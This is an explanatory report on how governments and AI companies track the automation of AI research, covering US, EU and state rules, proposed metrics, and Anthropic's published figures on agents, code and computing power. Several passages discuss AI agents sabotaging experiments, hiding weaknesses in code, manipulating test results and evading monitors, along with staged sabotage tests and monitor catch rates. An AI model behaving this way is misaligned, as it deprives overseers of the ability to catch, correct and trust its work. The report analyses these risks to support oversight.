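A White House executive order from the same week, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. NIST has only a consulting role. If the NSA director finds a model's capabilities strong enough, the model becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to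 other trusted partners. The order does not mention AI research automation and expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

A model that can automate much of AI research would probably also be good at finding flaws in software, so the cyber test might catch it anyway. But the 30 days are counted back from the model's release to outside partners, and by then the developer may have been using it in its own research for months.

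NIST's testing centre still exists, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. Companies may provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from across the government can take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reports that the centre has had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The centre could use this access to study AI research automation, but it currently has no public presidential instruction to do so.

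In September 2026, six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. An auditor could in principle look at how a company uses its own models, but a company that refused to allow this would not be breaking any law.

### The European code

The European Union is more explicit. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It places extra duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on the scale of a whole society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), lists fourteen kinds of model capability that can give rise to systemic risk. One is the capability "to automate AI research and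 development", listed separately from self-replication and self-improvement.

A company has to consider the capabilities on this list when it looks for systemic risks, but the Code requires it to assess only four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. AI research automation is covered under loss of control, because the Code gives "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one way people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The company must write scenarios for this risk, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

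If AI tripled the pace of research at Larkfield, the invented company, while its researchers remained firmly in charge, that would not obviously count as loss of control. Larkfield would still have to consider whether the speed created some other systemic risk. One factor the Code treats as relevant is whether a danger could develop faster than the safeguards against it. Larkfield would make that judgement itself, at least at first.

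The Code is stronger on forecasts. In its safety framework, a company must define tiers of risk and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate, and give an unredacted copy of the framework to the European AI Office, which supervises these companies. Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026 because of what it expected from future models, but outsiders did not get the forecast. Under the Code, a regulator could see such a forecast if the company had defined its tiers in terms of AI research automation.

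The most direct question about automating AI research requires a company to outline, for each model it reports on, how it will develop that model further over the next six months, "including through the use of other AI models". A high-level description is enough, so Larkfield could write that AI agents will help produce training data and code without disclosing how much of the work they do or how much faster it goes.

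Two other provisions could force a company to disclose more. It must review its framework if a change in how it develops models could make the risks unacceptable, and handing most of its research to AI agents might be such a change. It also has to justify any decision to test a model without an independent evaluator. OpenAI's tests of self-improvement in GPT-5.5 had no outside evaluator, so enforcing this requirement would be useful.

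Companies can choose whether to follow the Code. Those that do not must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI research automation indirectly, through rules on developers' internal use of their own models, but does not name it. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around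 human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of any risk assessments they make of this internal use.

The reporting rules differ in when officials find out and how much the public can read:

| Text | Who receives the information | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum of 2024 (rescinded) | The AI Safety Institute, from developers that agreed to tests | Before public release | No publication required |
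| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No publication required |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | When the model goes on the market, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A summary where needed to deal with systemic risk, without sensitive commercial details |
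| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The framework and a report on each new model, but not the summaries on internal use |

California's summaries are the only reports here that do not depend on a release, but the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A company does not have to report anything just because its research has become three times faster. The law therefore largely leaves out the main reason for treating AI research automation as a separate category, which is its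 effect on how soon other dangers arrive.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since its amendment in 2026, it has closely followed the California law and addresses the automation of AI research and development just as indirectly. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Congress could weaken both laws to some extent. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws.

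A hypothetical company, Larkfield, illustrates how these rules would work together. Larkfield finishes a powerful model in January and keeps it inside the company, where agents use it to build a successor. It starts selling the successor in October. In the spring, California might get a summary of the risks from internal use. The European AI Office would receive a full report in October, although an earlier report on one of Larkfield's older models might have outlined the plan. American federal agencies might get access to the successor in September if Larkfield volunteered and the model was good enough at cyberattacks. Larkfield could satisfy all these rules without telling anyone that its research had doubled in speed.

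### The case for and against a duty to report

More than 30 countries support the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment that lists steady progress, a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration as plausible courses for AI until 2030. The acceleration would happen if AI began to speed up AI research itself. The report is meant to inform policy and does not require companies to disclose anything.

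The best argument for a legal duty to disclose is that nobody outside a company can directly observe how much AI speeds up its research. A government with access to a model can test its ability to plan a cyberattack, but cannot learn from the model how many copies the company uses for research, what it uses them for or how much sooner the next model will be ready. For this it depends on figures that companies publish voluntarily, using their own definitions, and can stop publishing when the numbers become awkward. A duty would also be fairer to companies that are already open, because their competitors would have to disclose the same things.

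Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a government could begin by asking for records that a large developer should have anyway, such as which unreleased models its staff use and for what. These companies spend billions on computing power. California exempts smaller developers from its main duties, and the European Code allows them simpler procedures. A badly written law could still produce a lot of paperwork and few reliable numbers, because good measurements of productivity are expensive, requiring some people to work without AI, and cheap staff surveys give poor answers, as METR found at Anthropic.

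Secrecy is a bigger problem. A useful report would describe unreleased models, training methods and the use of computing power, all of which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services. A government office that held many such reports would be an attractive target. Publishing only a summary helps, and GovAI, a research organisation, has advised that companies report some of this information to governments in confidence. But independent researchers then cannot check the figures, and the public has to trust the agency as well as the company.

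The objection about competition is stronger against licensing than against reporting. The executive order of June 2026 attributes American leadership in AI to refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A company that has to wait for a permit loses time to its rivals, while one that has to file a report every three months can keep training. But reports could also speed up the race they were supposed to make safer, particularly if they leaked. If a government learns that a foreign company is close to automating its research, it may urge its own companies to go faster.

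A law could also lock in the wrong definition. Anthropic adjusted the baseline for its threshold twice within five months, and few legislatures could amend a law that often. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring companies to report the underlying facts and letting a regulator decide how to calculate acceleration from them. A company would then report the same facts even after changing its own threshold, and regulators could compare it with other companies.

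On balance, it seems justified to give the largest developers a narrow duty to report confidentially how they use AI internally and how much they expect it to speed up AI research. Reporting would cost them little compared with what they spend on research, and it would give governments information that no test of a released model can provide.

The reports' usefulness would then depend largely on who reads them. California sends its summaries to an office that mostly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. The British institute has the technical experience but relies on companies' cooperation. The European AI Office can now demand information, so if a company's six-month plan mentions AI agents, the office could ask how much the agents have sped up the company's research.

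## Which measures have been proposed

A government office that can ask how much AI agents have sped up a company's research still has to decide which figures to request. Benchmark scores are the obvious place to start because companies already publish them and outsiders can often reproduce them. Rising scores can also give early warning, since a model usually does well on a test before staff rely on it for the corresponding work. But benchmarks cover only part of what an AI company does, and in 2026 researchers at three organisations proposed ways to measure the rest.

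### Why benchmarks are no longer enough

Most benchmarks for AI research test software engineering. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real problems from public software projects. Toner and colleagues divide the work of an AI company into four ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. A realistic benchmark for these would need a company's code, datasets and records of past experiments, which companies keep secret. Public substitutes may already be in a model's training data, so a good score could partly reflect memorization.

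Scores for the top rungs may also not rise until shortly before AI can do everything. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest watching how quickly models climb the lower rungs. This gives some warning, but it assumes the step from experiments to strategy resembles the step from coding to experiments.

Another problem is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a long-standing test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and the differences between their scores could be due to chance. Tests of research ability can also saturate quickly. On one benchmark for reproducing research results, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024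 and reached saturation fifteen months later, according to Anthropic.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This is partly why the assessment was so subjective.

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it can in principle keep rising after models reach the top of ordinary benchmarks. METR establishes how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. When Chan and colleagues were writing in early 2026, the best model's horizon at 80% success was about 1 hour and 10 minutes.

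A model's time horizon is hard to measure once the model completes almost all of the longest tasks, because it fails too rarely to show where its success rate would fall to half. A horizon of 60 hours may then fit the results about as well as one of 20. METR estimated that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. In May 2026, METR said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, tasks four times as long would be enough for only about another six months.

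The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, Anthropic explains in a passage reposted on Ftrain, though it is easy to misread as the time a model can work by itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, but only one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly because METR tests models without human interruptions or real consequences, whereas in everyday use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it.

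Even a benchmark that covered every research task and never became too easy could not show whether anyone checks the AI's work, or whether safety teams benefit from AI as much as the teams that make models more capable.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues, in their March 2026 paper for GovAI, proposed 14 metrics to cover these questions. Some track how much of the research AI does, others the pace of AI progress or the oversight gap. They fall into four groups according to how a company would collect them:

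| Group | What the company would track | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks | Low |
| Experiments | Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | How often oversight systems catch staged sabotage by AI | Low to moderate |
| Experiments | Misaligned behaviour in tests, such as cheating or sabotage | Low to moderate |
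| Experiments | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Low |
| Surveys | AI use in high-stakes decisions | High |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate |
| Operations | Defects in AI output, by level of review | Moderate to high |
| Operations | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Moderate to high |
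| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high |
| Organisation | Distribution of computing power across activities | High |
| Organisation | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Moderate |
| Organisation | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high |

To measure how researchers spend their time, software would sort their on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI agent and checking its output. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing AI, that would be strong evidence of automation. The hours spent on review would also show how much oversight people provide. At Larkfield, the invented company, the researcher who cut her coding from 16 hours of a 40-hour week to 4 hours of a 28-hour week would spend about 14% of her time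 on it, down from 40%.

But the share would also fall if Larkfield sent her to more meetings. The software would not record an idea she had on the way home, and it could not distinguish an hour of careful review from an hour of scrolling. Detailed figures could reveal a company's priorities to its competitors, and employees may object to a program that monitors their screens.

Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. A company could attach it to the approval process for launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would report what oversight there was and whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Greater AI involvement would suggest more automation and a greater need for oversight, because mistakes in these decisions have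 worse consequences. The answers can be misleading, since researchers may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations, and they don't show whether the decisions were good. This is one of the most sensitive metrics because it would reveal a company's strategy and how it makes decisions.

Measuring defects requires a random sample of AI-written code changes, data analyses and records of how AI monitored training runs. For each item, the company would record what kind of review it received and any defects, including how serious they were and when someone found them. More defects would suggest a wider oversight gap. If the amount of review had stayed the same, they would also suggest that the AI's work needed more review.

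A fall in defects is hard to interpret because the AI may have improved, or it may be making mistakes that reviewers used to human errors do not notice. Researchers can also disagree about whether an analysis is flawed, and they may not discover a flaw until long after publication. Companies would be reluctant to publish these figures because they could expose poor oversight.

Chan and colleagues use defects and high-stakes decisions as their example of two metrics that could be especially worrying in combination. Suppose 5 of Larkfield's 50 major decisions each quarter depend on an AI analysis, and 2% of such analyses contain a serious error that nobody catches. A bad analysis then affects a major decision about once every two and a half years. If the number of decisions that depend on AI rises to 20 a quarter and the error rate stays the same, this happens about every seven and a half months.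 If the error rate rises to 6% but the number of decisions stays at 5, it happens about every ten months. If both rise, it happens more than once a quarter.

Each change by itself could have an innocent explanation. Managers may consult AI more often because it has proved reliable, and errors may increase because staff are trying it on harder work where little is at stake. Together, the figures would mean that Larkfield was trusting AI with more important decisions while the AI's work was getting worse. A regulator that received only one figure could easily miss this.

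Companies would also count the times an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, hide a weakness in code or manipulate test results. A rising count would mean a greater need for oversight even if every attempt failed. Some incidents will be ambiguous, because an agent that misunderstood its instructions can appear to be sabotaging the work. The count will also leave out any attempts that an AI successfully hides.

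The staged sabotage tests in the table could help with this. In these tests, a company tells an AI to misbehave in a copy of the company's research environment and measures how often its monitoring catches the attempt. If Larkfield catches 80% of staged attempts and finds 12 real ones in a year, the true number of real attempts may be around 15. But this estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to spot as staged ones, which is doubtful if an AI is trying to avoid detection.

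The organisational metrics are easier to collect because companies already keep most of the records. Large developers track their computing power and could report how much goes to training, experiments, customers and internal inference (running finished models for the company's own use). If internal inference grows faster than customer use, staff are probably handing more work to AI. If both grow together, the company may just be expanding. The comparison is unreliable when customer demand changes suddenly, or when a more efficient model does twice the research on the same chips. Companies guard this information closely, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing how much computing power their main training runs used.

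An even simpler measure is capital share, the percentage of a company's research and development spending that goes to computing. If Larkfield spends $160 million on computing and $40 million on researchers, and has no other research costs, its capital share is 80%. Replacing half of the researchers with agents that cost $20 million to run would raise it to 90%. But a 50% rise in chip prices would also raise it, from 80% to about 86%, even if Larkfield didn't change how it worked. A larger training run would have a similar effect. Capital share is therefore more informative alongside the distribution of computing power, which can show whether the extra money went to agents or to training. Chan and colleagues rate capital share as only moderately sensitive because it reveals less about a company's methods than that distribution does.

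Headcount could even rise as automation increases. Researchers become more valuable when AI makes them more productive, so a company may hire more of them until AI can do the work without them.

None of the 14 metrics directly tests whether people understand the research, for instance by asking researchers to explain AI-written work, even though oversight depends on that understanding. Many of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened. If AI did everything at Larkfield except choose the research direction, most of the figures would be close to their maximum, but people would still limit the pace of progress. Once AI could choose the direction too, progress could speed up dramatically while the figures barely changed.

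### A list of research tasks

Observers need a list of tasks before they can see which ones still depend on people. Denain, Kwon and Ho published a first attempt, Epoch AI's task list, in June 2026. They modelled it on O\*NET, an American database of about 1,000 occupations that economists use to study automation. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher includes the task "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI company does.

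Their own list sorts sixty-odd tasks into six categories: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running, for instance, includes monitoring training runs, maintaining large computing clusters and keeping released models available to users. They split up a task if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method.

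The table gives the full definition of each automation level and applies it to an invented example, an engineer at Larkfield who is responsible for a training run.

| Level | Definition | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Staff do not use AI, or it adds nothing | The engineer watches the charts herself |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but does not change how people work | She asks AI what an error message means |
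| AL2 | AI assists by speeding up or improving parts of the task, while a human does most of the work and reviews everything | AI draws the charts and marks unusual values |
| AL3 | AI collaborates by doing large chunks under close direction, while a human makes the decisions and puts the pieces together | She tells AI to search the logs and test two possible causes of a fault, then chooses the fix |
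| AL4 | AI leads, completing most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves | She tells AI to keep the run healthy overnight; it finds the fault and prepares a fix, which she approves |
| AL5 | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, fixes it and restarts the run |

At AL3 the engineer decides which steps to take, while at AL4 the AI does. The line between close direction and supervision will often be blurred, and Denain and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. The more concrete approach in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* could help. Its author tried to get the best available agents to do three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done.

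With a shared list of tasks, researchers could see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score does and does not cover. A company could ask staff how much AI helps with each task, or sort its records of AI use by task. Anthropic already uses the automation levels to report how much of its research Claude "leads", which Campbell (2026) discusses in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

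The share of automated tasks would still be a poor measure of the pace of research. Suppose AI leads 45 of 60 tasks at Larkfield, or 75%, but these account for only half of the staff's working hours. By Amdahl's law, output could then at most double, even if the 45 tasks took no human time. A better measure would weight tasks by the time people spend on them and would need regular updates as the work changed.

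The list is also based on how people do research. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, for example, if they have better ways to share results. Denain and colleagues point out that the list would miss any progress AI made in a completely different way.

### What new data could settle

The July 2025 Georgetown workshop produced its own set of indicators, which participants ranked. Toner and colleagues marked three that seemed both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace at which training techniques improve, and researchers' own impressions of what AI can do. Task length has since become harder to measure because leading models have reached the limit of METR's tasks.

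Several valuable indicators were hard to measure from the start. One is performance on "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or involve other people. Another is the ability to keep learning new facts and skills on the job. A third is the size and sophistication of the work that staff delegate to AI. Toner and colleagues suggest estimating this from how often people have to step in, or from the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship.

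The participants wanted this information but doubted that it would settle in advance whether progress will explode or plateau, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. A long period of rising automation is consistent with both views. Suppose Larkfield's capital share rose for two years and AI came to lead most of its coding. Someone who expected an explosion would take this as the start of one, but a person expecting a plateau could reply that AI had taken over the tasks that were easiest to specify and check, and that the next obstacle was therefore closer.

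People also interpret evidence of weakness differently. At the time of the workshop, AI systems struggled to operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Some people saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while others thought better software tools would soon fix it.

Researchers could still use data to answer narrower questions. If new human tasks kept appearing in successive versions of a task list, that would suggest a lasting role for people. Comparing the degree of automation with the pace of progress would show whether additional AI was bringing growing or shrinking returns to research, although the answer might come too late to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Forecasters could make such data more useful by stating in advance which results would change their minds.

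Other measures could show how far skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Toner and colleagues recommend tracking how much data AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar task, how useful training in simulations is for real work, and how well laboratories can automate physical experiments. If AI systems needed large amounts of new data and slow trial and error in every field, highly automated AI research might not affect the outside world for some time, which would give governments longer to respond even if progress inside the companies was very fast.

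### Who should collect what

Only companies can collect most of these figures. Chan and colleagues recommend starting with those that take the least effort, such as staff surveys, capital share, headcount and a list of what AI may do without approval. Tracking subversion attempts and defects takes more work. The list of permissions could be misleading if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them, so it is most useful alongside the survey of actual decisions.

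Another proposal is for companies to compare how much AI raises productivity in safety research and in capabilities research, because a company-wide average would hide any difference. If AI made a company's training team three times as productive but its safety team only one and a half times as productive, the company could decide to move staff or computing power to safety.

For governments, Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports on four of the most revealing metrics: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the distribution of computing power and capital share. The reports could give only industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets. But an average can hide the company a government most needs to know about. If four of five equally sized companies each used 10% of their computing power for internal inference and the fifth used 40%, the industry average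 would be 16%. An agency that will act on the figures should therefore see them for each company and publish only the total.

Toner and colleagues also warn that if the law demanded specific disclosures, company lawyers might gain more control over what staff told officials. Participants with government experience said that AI companies were often willing to share information informally. Informal requests and invited testimony avoid the problem, but companies can refuse them. A short list of mandatory figures would still allow informal exchange.

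Employees are another source of information, but whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and it is generally legal to automate research faster than anyone can supervise it. California's SB 53 includes protections designed for employees of AI companies. Toner and colleagues see these protections as a way to reveal important information in extreme cases.

Outside researchers can use LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many researchers a company employs. Published spending figures allow rough estimates of how the company divides its computing power, but not of how much goes to particular research tasks. Outsiders can also write time-tracking software and survey questions for several companies to use, which would make the results easier to compare.

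Independent checks are important because companies might understate automation to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to attract investors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data, including the surveys of researchers, under a standard procedure.

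## What AI companies report about their own use of AI

Most published figures on AI research automation so far come from the companies themselves. OpenAI released unusually detailed figures on 6 September 2026, and Anthropic did the same on 17 September, hoping other developers would copy its measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these metrics from inside the company, but it produced the September figures itself.

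### Anthropic's automation index

The figure that drew the most attention was that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. It comes from a prototype that Anthropic calls the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. Anthropic's own models rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. The 26% is the share of work rated AL4, where AI leads and a person supervises.

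The share of work at AL4 or above rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Roughly two thirds was therefore at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. Anthropic found no work at AL5, the fully autonomous level.

Work records are incomplete. An AI agent produces extensive logs, but a researcher may decide over lunch to abandon a project and leave no record of the decision. An index based on work records could therefore give too much weight to the kinds of work that AI does most.

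The ratings are another possible source of error. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and notes that the industry has no standard method. Wrongly rating one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 would add about seven percentage points to the share that Claude leads. But a constant bias could not explain the rise since February. If much of the work was already at AL3 then, the same bias would have pushed the February figure well above 1%.

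A sharp line between two levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented company, approved every step of an agent's work in February but only the finished result in August. Her task would move from AL3 to AL4. If many of her colleagues relaxed their supervision at about the same time, the share of AI-led work would jump even if the model had improved only a little. The index would then barely change while people got used to the new arrangement, however much the model improved.

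The result also depends on how much each task counts towards the total. Suppose Larkfield's research consists of ten tasks, three of which AI leads:

| Task | Does AI lead? | Staff hours per week now | Hours it would take without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed training jobs | Yes | 4 | 40 |
| Writing routine tests | Yes | 3 | 24 |
| Drawing charts | Yes | 3 | 16 |
| Writing code for experiments | No | 20 | 38 |
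| Cleaning training data | No | 10 | 17 |
| Analysing results | No | 15 | 20 |
| Designing experiments | No | 12 | 12 |
| Monitoring training runs | No | 8 | 10 |
| Reviewing other people's work | No | 10 | 8 |
| Choosing projects | No | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **3 of 10** | **100** | **200** |

If every task counts equally, AI leads 30% of Larkfield's work. Weighting tasks by the hours staff now spend on them gives a share of 10%, because people spend little time on tasks that AI does mostly by itself. Weighting them by the hours they would take without AI gives 40%. Larkfield could also raise the 30% figure by describing its work in more detail. If it split the fixing of failed jobs into three tasks, AI would lead 5 of 12 tasks, or 42%.

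Weighting the tasks by their hours without AI is the best way to measure how much human labour AI has taken over. Weighting them by present hours is more useful for judging how much faster the research could become, since the 90 hours a week that staff spend on the other seven tasks now limit the pace. A company that publishes such an index should therefore give at least these two versions, along with the list of tasks.

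Campbell reports that Anthropic believes any developer of leading models could produce a similar index from its own data and have a third party validate it. This would be most useful if the third party also chose the weights.

### How Anthropic watches its agents

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks all their actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total.

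A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and looks for problems that develop slowly or involve several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a human. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so it must read about 50 to 100 million a week. A human therefore sees roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this process.

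A low rate of blocked decisions is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of the harmful ones. If all 21,000 blocked decisions were harmful, the monitor missed about 2,400 others in August if it catches 90% of harmful decisions, and 21,000 if it catches half. Some of the blocked decisions were probably harmless, which would make both estimates smaller. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how often the monitor catches staged sabotage, one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed.

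The monitoring figures also don't measure how well staff understand the work. A study of its own workforce that Anthropic published on 16 October gives some reason for doubt. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian article on the study, reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. Employees described checking results and coordinating agents as serious limits on using more agents.

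In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more total hours than its employees for the first time. By August, agents in interactive sessions were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Agent hours are the time agents spent computing and using tools, whether or not the work was useful.

The agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. An agent that never waited could in theory do five times as much in the same session. A company can therefore get more out of its agents most easily by asking people for fewer decisions, but this would widen the oversight gap unless those decisions were unnecessary.

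The study also covers headcount, which Chan and colleagues thought might rise as AI made researchers more productive. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Beginners made up 27% of its technical hires in January 2025 and 9% in June 2026. AI may have contributed to this shift, but the company was also growing very fast and changing its structure, so the study cannot isolate the cause.

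### The share of computing power for safety

Anthropic's third measurement concerns computing power. In the week from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of its computing power for research and development driven by AI.

The second figure could mean that Anthropic devotes a larger share of its automated research to safety than of its other research. If both figures use the same definition of safety work, AI-driven work can have used at most about half of the research computing power that week, because otherwise its safety projects alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. The safety share of the remaining work must then have been below 6%.

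Anthropic calls the figures conservative and warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety. A researcher can spend months on a safety argument while using very little computing power, and one large training run can use more than hundreds of small safety experiments. A single week may also be unrepresentative. The figures would be more informative if Anthropic published them regularly, because if the definition stayed the same, a fall from 6% to 3% over a year would be hard to dismiss.

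### How much code AI writes

Companies have published figures on code for longer than on agents. In a June 2026 account of its AI use, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more. The two figures could both be accurate, because the leaders included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only lines that went into production.

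The lower figure may understate Claude's share. Anthropic cannot trace the origin of every line, and the code it does not attribute to Claude includes files generated by other software. The eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 supports this explanation. If up to 20% of the code in the second quarter of 2026 was not Claude's, that code could amount to 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers who have mostly stopped typing code are unlikely to have written that much by hand.

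Anthropic uses two different baselines for the eightfold increase in code per engineer, 2024 in one passage and the average for 2021 to 2025 in another. These should not give exactly the same result, because code per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, which makes the average for the longer period higher.

A more recent figure is much higher. In October 2026, Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing with a Form S-1, the document in which an American company describes its business to investors. Anthropic reported in an amended version that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was more than 45 times that of 2024.

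At face value, code per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Part of the difference might come from a change of measure, since the June figure is for the typical engineer and the filing's is an average. Suppose nine of Larkfield's ten engineers produce 8 times as much code as in 2024, while the tenth runs a large fleet of agents and produces 378 times as much. The typical engineer's output is then 8 times its 2024 level, and the average is 45 times. Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing or state how much of the generated code reaches production without human changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out.

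Even an exact figure for the share of code written by AI would be a weak guide to productivity. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

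The share of Google's code that is attributed to AI depends heavily on how it is measured. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the figure at well over 30%. Google researchers had already reported 50% in June 2024, but they divided the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed, leaving out pasted code. All these figures cover Google as a whole, including its search engine and office software, and predate much of the growth in coding agents, so they are a poor guide to how Google DeepMind does research today.

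### What Claude does with a fixed goal

Anthropic also tests each new model on a miniature research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

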